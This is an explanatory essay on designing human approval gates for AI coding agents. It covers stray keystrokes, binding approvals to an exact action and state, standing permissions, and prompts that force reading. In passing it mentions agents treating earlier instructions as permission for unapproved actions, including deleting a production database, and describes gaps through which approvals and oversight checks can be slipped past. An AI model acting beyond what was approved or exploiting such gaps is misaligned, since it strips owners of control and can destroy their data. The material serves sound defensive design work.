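Suppose the agent is already connected to the production database when it asks to delete rows. The owner has just approved a harmless request and presses Enter again, unsure whether the first press registered. Times count from when the deletion prompt appears.

| Time (ms) | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| −150 | The gate fixes the deletion and creates identifier 41. | Prepare |
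| −60 | The owner presses Enter again. The keystroke waits in the buffer. | Prepare |
| 0 | The prompt appears with the production server's name and the number of rows. | Show |
| 5 | The gate discards the waiting Enter. The key is still down. | Clear, then Release |
| 90 | The owner lets go, and the timer starts. | Wait |
| 600 | The owner taps Enter once more. The gate discards it. | Release |
| 680 | The owner lets go, and the timer starts again. | Wait |
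| 1,680 | The timer ends. | Armed |
| 4,200 | The owner has noticed the server's name and refuses. | Close |

Without the gate, the Enter from 60 ms before the prompt appeared could have started the deletion.

In the second run, the connection points to the test database, and the owner's hands are off the keyboard.

| Time (ms) | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| −150 | The gate fixes the deletion and creates identifier 42. | Prepare |
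| 0 | The prompt appears with the test server's name and 200 rows. | Show |
| 5 | The gate finds no waiting input and no key down, so the timer starts. | Clear, Release, then Wait |
| 1,005 | The timer ends. | Armed |
| 3,400 | The owner presses Enter, and the interface attaches identifier 42. | Armed |
| 3,401 | The gate accepts the approval and cancels the identifier. | Close |
| 3,550 | The owner accidentally taps Enter again. Identifier 42 is no longer valid, so nothing happens. | Close |

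If another prompt had appeared at 3,500 ms, the second tap would have been too early to approve it too. But the gate checks only the timing of the owner's answer. If a script switches the connection to production after 3,401 ms and before the deletion runs, none of these seven states will stop it.

### Why a short delay doesn't make people read

In the first run, the owner could have pressed Enter at 1,700 ms without reading anything, and the deletion would have gone ahead. Most adults read about four words in a second, so they can't read a long command and its target in that time. A person who answers dozens of prompts a day will soon learn when the button starts working and press it then.

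Swan's colleague wanted a delay shorter than the time people normally take to find the button on a prompt, so that users wouldn't notice it. Such a delay gives them no reason to look more carefully, so it would probably have changed little in Anthropic's test with planted prompts, unless many of the approvals there were accidental.

People who notice a delay may turn it off. Some early Firefox users set it to zero, and Ruderman found that they mistook it for an attempt to force them to read, although its purpose was to stop accidental input. In a later discussion at Mozilla, a commenter said that most people who found the setting changed it to zero. Ruderman also pointed out that expert users were the most at risk of accidental input, since they type and double-click faster than they can react to something unexpected.

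Hiding the delay can confuse people as well. In 2023, testers at Mozilla reported a button that seemed broken because Firefox was silently ignoring early clicks, and a colleague suggested showing it as disabled during the delay. One reader of Ruderman's post, who had also misunderstood the countdown, proposed adding a line of text to explain its purpose. An approval gate could similarly explain that the pause is there to catch stray keystrokes and that users still have to check the command themselves.

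## Tying an approval to one action in one state

An approval can authorise something dangerous if conditions change before the action runs, even when the person waited for the gate and read the whole prompt. For example, the owner might approve a harmless action just before a script switches the database connection. To prevent this, the gate has to record what the owner approved and compare it with what is about to happen.

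### When the facts change after the check

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program then acts as though it were still true. In the standard example, a program checks that a user may change a file, but somebody makes the file's name point to a different file before the program opens it by name. As Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents*, a file's path is not a stable reference to the file itself. The name of a database connection isn't a stable reference to a server either.

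Software can also change a pending action's arguments after someone approves it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that in four of the eight agent frameworks where they could measure this, the action that ran could differ from the one the approver had seen.

Sometimes the reason for an approval no longer holds, even though the action and target are the same. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that handles insurance claims and must involve a senior reviewer for payouts of $5,000 or more. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the money is paid, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim now needs a senior reviewer.

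### Tests with language-model agents

Research on this problem in agents is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, counted only two papers on it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) carried out the first study, *Mind the Gap*. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and kept 66 that involved at least two steps. In 56 of these, a later step relied on something read earlier, such as an inbox or a calendar, staying the same. Most of these tasks could therefore be affected by a change between the two steps, although the researchers' labels don't show how often such changes happen.

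Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of steps detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Joining the two steps of a pair into one operation worked better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks. With all three defences, the share of completed runs with the vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The researchers don't explain why so few runs were vulnerable when 55 of the plans were.

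Joining the check and the action into one step works when a machine does the checking. When a person does it, the gap between the check and the action includes the time they take to answer, which may be hours. The gate can still run a second check after the approval and join that check to the action.

Jiang and colleagues studied agents that operate web browsers. They built nine test cases in which the page changes while the agent is deciding what to do, and added five real websites. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 before the agent clicks. In another, a subscription box appears over the link the agent is about to click.

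All ten agents in the test failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved into that spot. Agents that found buttons through the page's code often coped with layout changes but still bought at the wrong price. Identifying the target precisely therefore helps only against clicking the wrong target. Jiang and colleagues propose watching the page while the agent plans and cancelling the action if anything relevant changes. This leaves a gap of about 100 milliseconds between the last check and the click.

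### A procedure for binding

Binding ties an approval to one action in one state, so that any change voids it. A gate can do this in seven steps:

1. Before showing the prompt, the gate works out the exact action with all its arguments, the identity of the target, and the facts that bear on the decision.
2. It writes these in a standard format and computes a digest, a short string that will almost certainly come out different if anything in the record changes.
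3. It builds the prompt from the same record, so that the person sees what the digest covers.
4. When the person approves, the gate stores the digest with the person's identity, an expiry time and a limit of one use.
5. Immediately before running the action, the gate reads the target and the facts again and recomputes the digest.
6. If the digests differ, or the approval has expired or already served once, the gate voids it and shows a new prompt.
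7. If everything matches, the gate marks the approval as used and then runs the action.

The gate stores the approver's identity because the right to approve can depend on the facts too. A junior employee's approval may be enough for a $4,800 claim but not for a $7,200 one.

If the last step fails halfway, it matters whether the gate marked the approval as used before or after the action. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the bank's reply gets lost. If the gate marks an approval as used only after a confirmed success, a retry could pay twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by marking the approval as used before the action starts. A crash doesn't restore the approval, so a retry needs a new one.

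Other published designs cover parts of this procedure. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call when it requests approval and later runs the saved copy, so the arguments can't change while the person is deciding. But a saved command to delete rows through the connection "main" will run on whatever server "main" points to at that later time.

*Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer that evaluates an approved action again against the current state, so a person's approval alone doesn't authorise it. In *Right to History* (2026), an approved action goes back through the automatic checks because permissions may have changed during the wait, and a request unanswered by the time limit counts as refused. These checks apply the system's rules but don't establish that the person's reasons for approving still hold. For example, if the rules allow an approved deletion on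 either server, the deletion on production passes the checks.

Comparing digests also misses a fact that changes and then changes back. If the connection points to production for a minute and then returns to the test server, the digests still match. Bhadane and colleagues log every change, and an approval that becomes void stays void even if the old value returns. This is stricter than the database owner needs, but it makes sense where something else may have acted on the temporary value.

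### Binding the database deletion

Suppose the owner approves the deletion at 10:00:00, a script switches the connection at 10:00:20, and the agent is ready to delete at 10:00:40.

| Item | At approval | Just before the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Delete sessions last used before 1 January | Delete sessions last used before 1 January |
| Connection name | main | main |
| Server's own identifier | test-07 | prod-01 |
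| Rows the command matches | 200 | 640,000 |

A gate that recorded only the command and the connection name would find a match and run the deletion. If the record also includes the server's identifier and the number of rows, the digests differ and the gate voids the approval. The new prompt should highlight what changed, because people who have just approved a similar prompt can easily miss the difference.

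The script can still switch the setting after the second check if the gate reads the server's identifier over one connection and then opens another to run the command. The gate should therefore run the command over the same connection it checked. It can also use a transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo until the software commits them. If the command deletes more rows than the owner approved, the gate undoes the deletion.

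Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, extends this to every change a command causes. In their example, somebody approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". If the company blocks the vendor before the update runs, the approval becomes void. If the vendor is still in good standing, EffectMatch runs the update inside a transaction and records everything the database writes. A trigger (code that a database runs automatically when data changes) also inserts a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch compares the two changes with the one approved change and undoes both.

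In tests on three database tasks, the researchers planted faults such as a trigger that wrote extra data. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs, while a rule that inspected only the visible commands accepted all 27. On 206 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 618 fault-free runs.

These results depend on having a correct outcome to compare against. The researchers wrote some of these outcomes by hand and took others from earlier successful runs, but an owner who approves a command may know only roughly what it will do. Many systems also can't hold a change for inspection. Once an agent has sent an email, comparing the outcome with the approval can stop the agent from going further but can't unsend the email.

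### What to put in the record

A record with too few facts misses dangerous changes, while one with too many voids approvals for no good reason. Suppose each fact in the record has a chance p of changing while the action waits, independently of the others. With n facts, the chance that the approval becomes void is:

P(void) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a record of three facts voids about 6% of approvals, and a record of 20 facts voids about 33%. If every new prompt faces the same risk, the owner answers an average of 1.06 prompts per action with the short record and 1.5 with the long one. The extra prompts look almost the same as earlier ones, which encourages people to approve without reading.

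To limit this, Bhadane and colleagues record only the inputs that the decision used. The new estimate voids the approval of the $4,800 claim, but a new phone number for the claimant would not. They replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. Their software stopped 14 of the affected actions before they ran and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. They compared it with a system designed never to recheck an approval, so the test shows that their design works as specified but doesn't show that it beats a simpler check made when the action runs.

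Software can log every input an insurance rule reads, but it can't log which facts made the owner think a deletion was safe. The designer has to guess those facts, and the most likely ones are those shown in the approval prompt.

Recording a limit instead of an exact value also avoids needless prompts. If the owner approves deleting "at most 250 rows", the approval still holds when the number rises from 200 to 203. The prompt has to show the limit, since that is what the owner is approving.

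### How long an approval should last

An expiry time is useful even if the gate repeats all its checks, because those checks can't cover every fact that matters. A colleague might tell the owner that the testers still need the old rows. Nothing in the database has changed, so the digests match, but the owner would no longer approve the deletion. The owner's reasons are less likely to change during an approval that lasts five minutes than during one that lasts all day.

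Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals go out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. For each proposed adjustment, they tested whether an automatic checker would give the same verdict eight steps later. The verdict changed, in either direction, in 5.3% of cases in one system and 48.4% in another. In two systems, the rate was already close to 48% after a single step. A step isn't the same length of time in every system, but the spread suggests that no single expiry time suits every kind of action.

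Their solution gives each approval its own lifetime, up to a fixed maximum:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / average recent change per step

Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets. It is losing 6%, and that figure has recently moved by about half a percentage point per step. The margin is 4 percentage points, so the approval lasts 4 / 0.5 = 8 steps. Among approvals that were correct when the checker gave them, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become wrong after eight steps without this expiry rule, compared with between 0% and 1.8% with it. The rule lowers the share by rejecting approvals that are likely to have expired, and at a human gate each rejection would mean another prompt.

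Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden change can come sooner than estimated. A database connection switches to production instantly rather than gradually, so an expiry time can't replace the second check.

### Payment codes tied to an amount and a payee

European law requires banks to tie a customer's approval to a specific payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers online payments that require strong authentication (at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone). The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and generate a code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once.

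Tying a payment's approval to the amount and the payee is enough because most of what can go wrong is paying the wrong sum or the wrong person, and these details rarely need to change in the short time between approval and payment. No two facts describe a shell command's effects as well, so a gate for a coding agent needs a different record for each type of action.

The regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that an account number such as an IBAN can do this. But a customer who knows a plumber by name may not notice that the account number on an invoice belongs to somebody else, and the code then ties the payment to the wrong account. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that euro-area payment providers have had to offer a name check on euro transfers since October 2025. A prompt about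 a database also needs both a familiar name and an exact identifier, because the owner may recognise "customer orders" but not "prod-01".

The European Parliament is due to vote on replacement payment legislation on 14 December 2026. According to The Paypers, most of it would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Code reviews that lapse after new changes

Software teams deal with the same problem when they review code. A programmer submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and a colleague approves it. If the programmer then adds more changes, the approval covers code that the colleague never saw. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that records the exact differences at the time of approval and dismisses the approval if they change.

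GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that the site used to combine approvals from separate pull requests with the same commit and target branch. A pull request could therefore go through without enough approvals of its own. Since 2023, an approval has counted only for the pull request the reviewer was viewing. Approvals can also lapse when the merge base (the latest commit the two branches share) changes, since that can alter what the pull request adds.

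GitLab, a rival site, had the opposite problem. It removed approvals whenever a programmer added commits, even if they had only brought their work up to date with the main version. According to GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests*, programmers had to ask for approval again even when nothing had functionally changed. GitLab now compares a fingerprint of the differences instead, and its *Feedback* reports that it completed this change in version 16.7. However, GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase* describes harmless updates that still sometimes remove approvals.

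Teams can also limit which approvals lapse. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes an option to remove an approval only if new changes affect files the approver is responsible for. On GitHub, a team can keep all old approvals if someone other than the last contributor approves the latest version. GitHub calls this a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, but advises dismissing old reviews if the team worries about someone slipping in unapproved code.

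The same code change can behave differently once the code around it has changed. GitHub lets teams require that a change pass automated tests against the latest main branch before it is merged, so the reviewer doesn't have to repeat the review every time the main branch changes. An approval gate could similarly have software recheck the facts it can check reliably, and return the action to the person only when a check fails.

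Software that voids approvals in the background can briefly leave an old approval in force after new changes arrive. In GitLab's *Approved merge request can introduce extra unverified changes without requiring a re-approve*, a user reported that this lasted a few seconds. Such software should therefore also check approvals at the moment of merging.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission is anticipatory approval by design, so a gate can't bind it to an exact action in a known state.

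Claude Code users can write an allow-rule that lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written one by hand as of June 2026. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which run code in languages such as Python. A Python rule, for example, covers every command that starts with "python". Because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. If all three percentages refer to active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that allowed almost anything.

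These figures don't show what agents did under the rules, and some users may have run their agents in isolated environments where a broad rule does little harm.

Some standing permissions can be reasonable. A developer whose agent runs the same tests 60 times a day learns nothing from approving each run, and the repetition makes it harder to notice an unusual request. A standing rule also lets the developer think the decision through once, when no work is waiting on it. But even a narrow rule can allow more than it seems to. A command that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may be able to edit those files. Tying the rule to the files' current contents would prevent this, but the rule would then lapse every time the agent improved a test, so running the tests in an isolated environment is more practical.

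According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" in a permission prompt only when the prompt can show everything that choice would allow. Permission to edit files ends with the session. Permission to run a shell command covers only that command in that project, but it is permanent, even though shell commands can do more damage than edits. While Anthropic's automated check is on, Claude Code suspends permission rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the check. Those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

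The European payment rules show how to add limits. A customer must authenticate fully to create or change a list of trusted payees or a series of equal payments to one payee. Banks may also skip full authentication for a contactless payment of up to €50, but only while the customer's contactless payments since the last full authentication total no more than €150 or number no more than five. The limit on each payment caps a single loss, and the cumulative limit ensures that the customer's identity is checked again.

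A database owner could similarly let an agent delete up to 500 rows at a time from test-07 until Friday, with a new approval prompt after every five deletions. The gate would check the server and the number of rows before each deletion, as a railway interlocking checks the track before each train on an automatic route. The rule still can't account for facts that only the owner knows, which is a reason to have it expire soon.

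### Approving a whole plan

Some agents present a plan before they start, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. But approving a plan is also advance consent. Suppose an agent proposes to back up the test database, find the old rows, delete them and run the tests. If the owner approves the plan, they consent to the deletion before anyone knows how many rows the agent will find.

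Approving a plan can authorise later actions if the plan sets limits that software can check. With a plan to "delete up to 500 rows from test-07", the gate can compare the actual deletion with those terms and, if it matches, let it run without another prompt. Almost any deletion would fit a plan to "clean up old data", so the owner has approved only a goal and the gate still needs a separate approval for each deletion. A plan also can't authorise the agent's response to a problem nobody foresaw.

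Payment law lets a customer approve a batch of payments together, which is similar to approving a plan. The code for the batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. That wording doesn't tie the code to each payee's share. If one supplier is due €900 and another €100, swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, one file might also contain thousands of account numbers, far more than a customer could realistically check. A plan for an agent needs limits on each step as well as on the total, and has to be short enough for somebody to read.

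The approval should also lapse if the plan changes. Zhang and colleagues bind each approval to one revision of the plan and treat a retry or corrective action as new work that needs its own approval.

Agents have sometimes treated earlier instructions as permission for actions that nobody had approved. The gate's software, not the agent, should therefore decide whether an action falls within a plan, using the limits shown to the person who approved it. At PocketOS, a plan limited to the staging environment would not have covered deleting the production database, so a gate that compared the agent's call with the plan would have paused the deletion for the owner to decide.

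## Responses that require reading the prompt

If the owner always approves by pressing Enter, they can do it without reading the prompt, even when the gate pauses at the right moment and rechecks the facts before the action runs. A designer can instead require an answer that depends on the particular prompt, such as the name of the server. An owner who responds out of habit then gives a wrong answer, or none, and the action doesn't run.

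Much of the evidence for such designs comes from studies between 2007 and 2021 that tested them on email attachments, software installers and diet advice, mostly with people doing short paid tasks online. The results show fairly well which designs people can get through without reading, but they are a poor guide to how many dangerous commands a developer would catch.

### Matching a number from another screen

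When someone signs in to a work account with a password, many companies also send an approval request to the account holder's phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the account holder approves one. Weinert (2022) reported in a Microsoft blog post, *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. A simple request only requires the user to tap "approve" or enter a PIN, without knowing anything about the sign-in.

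That 1% is far below the 86.4% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command, probably because a sign-in request looks odd when the account holder isn't signing in, whereas an agent's dangerous request arrives in the middle of a job the user started. But 1% is enough for an attacker with many stolen passwords. If 300 account holders each get one request and decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

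With number matching, the sign-in screen shows a number, and the account holder has to type it into the phone app. Someone who isn't signing in has no number to type. *Implementing Number Matching*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that each request has its own numbers, so an attacker gains little by sending more. Microsoft began requiring number matching for approval notifications in its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*. TechPlugged's *Microsoft unveils new 2FA security feature that's less annoying* gives the starting date as 8 May 2023.

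Copying the number from the sign-in screen takes a few seconds and soon becomes automatic, but that doesn't weaken the defence, because people can't enter a number from habit if they haven't seen it. But a correct number shows only that the person who entered it could see the sign-in screen or was talking to someone who could. An attacker can phone the account holder, pose as the IT department and read the number out.

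In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) began replacing number matching with a yes-or-no confirmation for people who sign in on the same device that runs Authenticator. The company wanted to make signing in easier, and matching the number proves little on a single device, since anyone holding the phone can see both the sign-in screen and the Authenticator prompt. An attacker elsewhere would be using a different device, and number matching is unchanged for those sign-ins, according to Microsoft's documentation (2025).

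Number matching suits an approval gate if the agent runs on one machine and the owner approves its actions on another. It shows that the owner is looking at the right session, which matters when they run several agents at once. If the number and the prompt appear in the same terminal window, the owner can copy the number without reading the command.

### Highlighting, swiping and retyping

A more demanding response makes the person work with the information that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this on people who didn't know the study was about security. The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to review three online games. They secretly ran the third game's website, which showed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in.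 Some participants saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

The dialog was shown to 2,277 people, each of whom saw one of 12 versions. In the swipe version, they had to drag the mouse pointer across the publisher's name before they could install. In the retype version, they had to type the name, with pasting disabled. Another version drew a moving yellow highlight from the install option to the name and blocked installation for five seconds. People could always cancel without doing any of this. Afterwards, participants tried to pick the publisher's name from a list, which helped separate those who installed the fake software without noticing the name from those who noticed it and installed anyway.

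| Version of the dialog | Installed the fake, didn't recognise its name | Installed the fake, recognised its name | Installed the genuine software | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51% | 10% | 63% | 0.96 |
| Name in yellow on black | 32% | 7% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Swipe across the name | 26% | 10% | 56% | 0.65 |
| Moving highlight and five-second wait | 15% | 17% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Retype the name | 8% | 24% | 60% | 0.54 |

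With the plain dialog, people installed the fake software almost as often as the genuine software, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Retyping cut the ratio nearly in half. Swiping reduced it less, and the difference from the plain dialog wasn't statistically significant.

Retyping almost eliminated installations by people who hadn't taken in the name, but it didn't ensure that people who read the name drew the right conclusion from it. Of the 96 people in the retyping group, 31 still installed the fake software, and 23 of those 31 could identify the misspelled name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the misspelling and installed anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

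Cloud services and code-hosting sites often ask users to type the name of whatever they are about to delete. This helps an owner who believes the agent is working on test-07, because typing "prod-01" gives them several seconds to notice the difference. It doesn't help if the owner doesn't know what prod-01 is, or if the danger comes from the number of rows affected rather than the choice of server. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt stated the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps. Designers therefore have to choose the right fact to display before choosing how to make people read it.

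Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 573 people, in which a game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 41 of 81 people granted access to all their files, compared with 2 of the 28 who had to retype the permission. Fewer people also granted the harmless cookie request when they had to retype it, 7 of 30 compared with 47 of 82 with the plain dialog. The groups were small, but many people seem to have decided that the game wasn't worth the typing. A developer who needs an agent to finish a job can't give up so easily, and may turn the gate off instead.

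### How these responses hold up with repetition

People saw the install dialog only once, so Bravo-Lillo and colleagues designed a third experiment to wear down participants' attention. They asked participants to dismiss as many pop-ups as they could in five minutes. A line of text in each pop-up showed how many they had dismissed, which they didn't need to know. For most groups, the line changed after two and a half minutes to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. As mentioned earlier in connection with habituation, only 14% noticed the change at once.

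Of the people who had to swipe across the line each time, 58% noticed immediately, as did 73% of those who had to retype it. Yellow text on black had worked about as well as swiping on the install dialog, but here 15% noticed immediately, hardly more than with no highlighting. A bright colour seems to attract attention mainly while it is new.

This test was easier than reviewing an agent's command because the new text told people which button to press. The researchers also acknowledge that people irritated by the slower pop-ups had more reason to try "No" as soon as it became available. The figures may therefore exaggerate how much swiping and retyping help.

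In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) varied how many pop-ups people saw before the change. They concluded that swiping and retyping appeared to resist habituation, because people noticed the change about as often after many pop-ups as after a few. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated part of the study with the same software and got a less encouraging result for swiping. They didn't repeat the retyping test.

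| Pop-ups seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the replication, swiping still more than doubled the share of people who noticed after 20 pop-ups, but its effect had shrunk by about a third. The median time to answer a swipe pop-up also fell, from 32 seconds for the first to under five seconds for the twentieth, compared with about two seconds for a plain one.

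People can learn to make the gesture without reading, because it is the same whatever the text says. Retyping is harder to do automatically, because different text needs different keystrokes. Busse and colleagues note that in the 2014 study, practice didn't make people faster at retyping, and those who had seen more pop-ups were more likely to notice the change. Participants also found retyping annoying. If it added ten seconds to each prompt, someone answering 100 prompts a day would spend about 17 extra minutes.

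Retyping can still become routine if the text rarely changes. An owner whose agent always works on test-07 will soon type "test-07" without looking. That habit is harmless as long as the gate compares the typed name with the real target, because "test-07" won't authorise a deletion on prod-01. The gate would be much weaker if it required a fixed phrase such as "delete", because the same phrase would authorise any deletion, safe or disastrous.

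### Making people wait

A forced wait is the easiest of these measures to build. Unlike the half-second or one-second delays that catch stray clicks, it is meant to give people time to read. But it doesn't prove that they read the prompt, because they can spend the wait in another window and approve the action when they return.

The install-dialog experiment combined the wait with a moving highlight, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from waiting. The permission experiment is a better guide because it compared a five-second wait with a ten-second one. After five seconds, 27% of people granted the dangerous permission and 36% granted the harmless one. After ten seconds, 19% granted the dangerous one and 24% the harmless one. The longer wait made people less likely to grant either permission, but no better at telling the two requests apart. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so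 the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

In the 2014 follow-up, some of the designs that didn't make people interact with the text lost their effect as people got used to them. A ten-second wait would take as long as the retyping in the earlier example, and there is weaker evidence that anyone reads during it.

### Dialogs that keep changing

Another approach is to vary the dialog so that no single sequence of keys or clicks always works. *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín Salomón, 2007) applied this approach to email attachments that might carry viruses. *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes the method in detail. When someone clicked a risky attachment, the email program asked questions, such as whether the message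 referred to a meeting the person didn't remember. The answers appeared in a different order each time, and the option to open the attachment stayed inactive for a few seconds.

Thirteen people played office workers handling ten emails, two with attachments they needed for their work and eight with suspicious attachments. They opened 79% of the suspicious attachments with the ordinary dialogs and 52% with the changing ones. They opened nearly all the necessary attachments in both cases, so the likelihood ratio fell from 0.79 to about 0.54.

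The design of the experiment probably exaggerates the improvement. Villamarín Salomón kept only people who had opened at least half of the suspicious attachments in the first round, which always used the ordinary dialogs. Some of them would have scored better in the second round anyway, because their first score was unusually bad. The new dialogs also explained common tricks used by attackers, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining improvement came from the changing order.

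Varying which fact the owner has to supply, such as the server on one occasion and the number of rows on the next, makes more sense than shuffling the "Approve" and "Refuse" buttons. If the buttons were shuffled, an owner who always clicks the one on the left would approve half of the dangerous actions and half of the safe ones. The catch rate would rise from zero to 50%, but the likelihood ratio would stay at 1. Careful owners would also sometimes click the wrong button.

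The experiment with permission warnings on Android phones showed that changing a prompt's appearance can also slow habituation. But the change affects the reviewer's attention, so the gate can't use the response to check whether it worked.

### Answers that somebody checks later

People may answer more carefully if they know that someone will check. In a separate experiment, Villamarín Salomón warned participants that the company's auditors would see their answers, and punished those who opened suspicious attachments. They lost access to their email for three minutes after the first offence and six minutes after the second. After each further offence, they lost access for another six minutes and a dollar was deducted from their pay. Among the seven participants, the share of suspicious attachments opened fell from 66% to 27%, and all seven still opened both attachments they needed.

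This looks better than the changing dialogs alone, and Brustoloni and Villamarín Salomón also found that adding audits reduced risky choices further. But the experiment had only seven participants, selected in the same way as in the other one. The punishment came seven seconds after the mistake, whereas an audit of an agent's approvals might take days. With only two necessary attachments per person, the experiment also couldn't show whether punishment made people refuse too often.

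The participants disliked the audits. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the system to a friend at 1.9 out of 5. Some thought the penalties were unfair because the dangerous message had appeared to come from a colleague. In another experiment, Villamarín Salomón rewarded people with praise and prizes for opening the right attachments and rejecting the wrong ones. The rewarded participants improved more than those who were penalized, and rated the system 3.4. The comparison is rough because the two groups worked through somewhat different sets of emails.

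Busse and colleagues tested incentives on a much larger scale, with 1,236 people. Some participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and lost all of it, at most 50 cents, if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. They answered wrongly 12 to 14 percentage points less often than people with nothing at stake. Since even a stake this small may reduce errors that much, Anthropic's testers might also have caught more dangerous commands if the code had been their own.

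An approval looks the same whether or not the owner read the prompt. A gate can collect better evidence by asking the owner for a short reason and storing it with everything the prompt displayed, so that a colleague can audit a sample. The gate should require the reason to mention something specific to the action, because otherwise "cleanup" would soon become the standard reason for every deletion. The audit gives owners an incentive to read the prompt, but they will learn to ignore the audit if nobody ever follows up on bad reasons. It also takes place after the action, so it can't bring back a deleted database.

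### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A person who sees a recommendation first tends to look for reasons to agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of interrupting this tendency. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI gave advice and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. One design made people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they asked. The study compared these with ordinary designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

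When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the three interrupting designs. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI advice got 49% of the same questions right, so the interruptions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

People did about equally well with the interrupting and ordinary designs across all the questions, including those where the AI was right. This suggests that the interruptions also led them to reject some good advice, much as a stricter approval gate leads to more false refusals. A stricter gate can still be worthwhile, because refusing a safe command usually wastes a few minutes, while approving a dangerous one can do far more harm.

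Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. They did find that people performed worse when the AI was wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted more. A company that chose its approval prompt by employee preference could therefore easily end up with the least effective one. The interruptions also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't.

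Choosing ingredients without help is also easier than reviewing a shell command without help. A developer may have no independent opinion about whether a 15-line script is safe, but the owner of a database usually knows which server the agent should use and roughly how much it should delete, and can state both before seeing the agent's request.

### Two prompts for the same deletion

In the database example, a script has switched the connection from the test server to production, and the agent is about to delete 640,000 rows instead of 200. An ordinary prompt might look like this:

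> The agent wants to delete sessions last used before 1 January.
>
> Server: prod-01 (production). Rows: 640,000.
>
> Press Enter to approve or Esc to refuse.

Everything the owner needs is there, but Enter is also the right key for approving 200 rows on the test server, so the owner can press it out of habit. The second prompt shows the same facts but needs a different response:

> The agent wants to delete sessions last used before 1 January.
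>
> Server: prod-01 (production). Rows: 640,000.
>
> To approve, type the environment and the number of rows. To refuse, press Esc.

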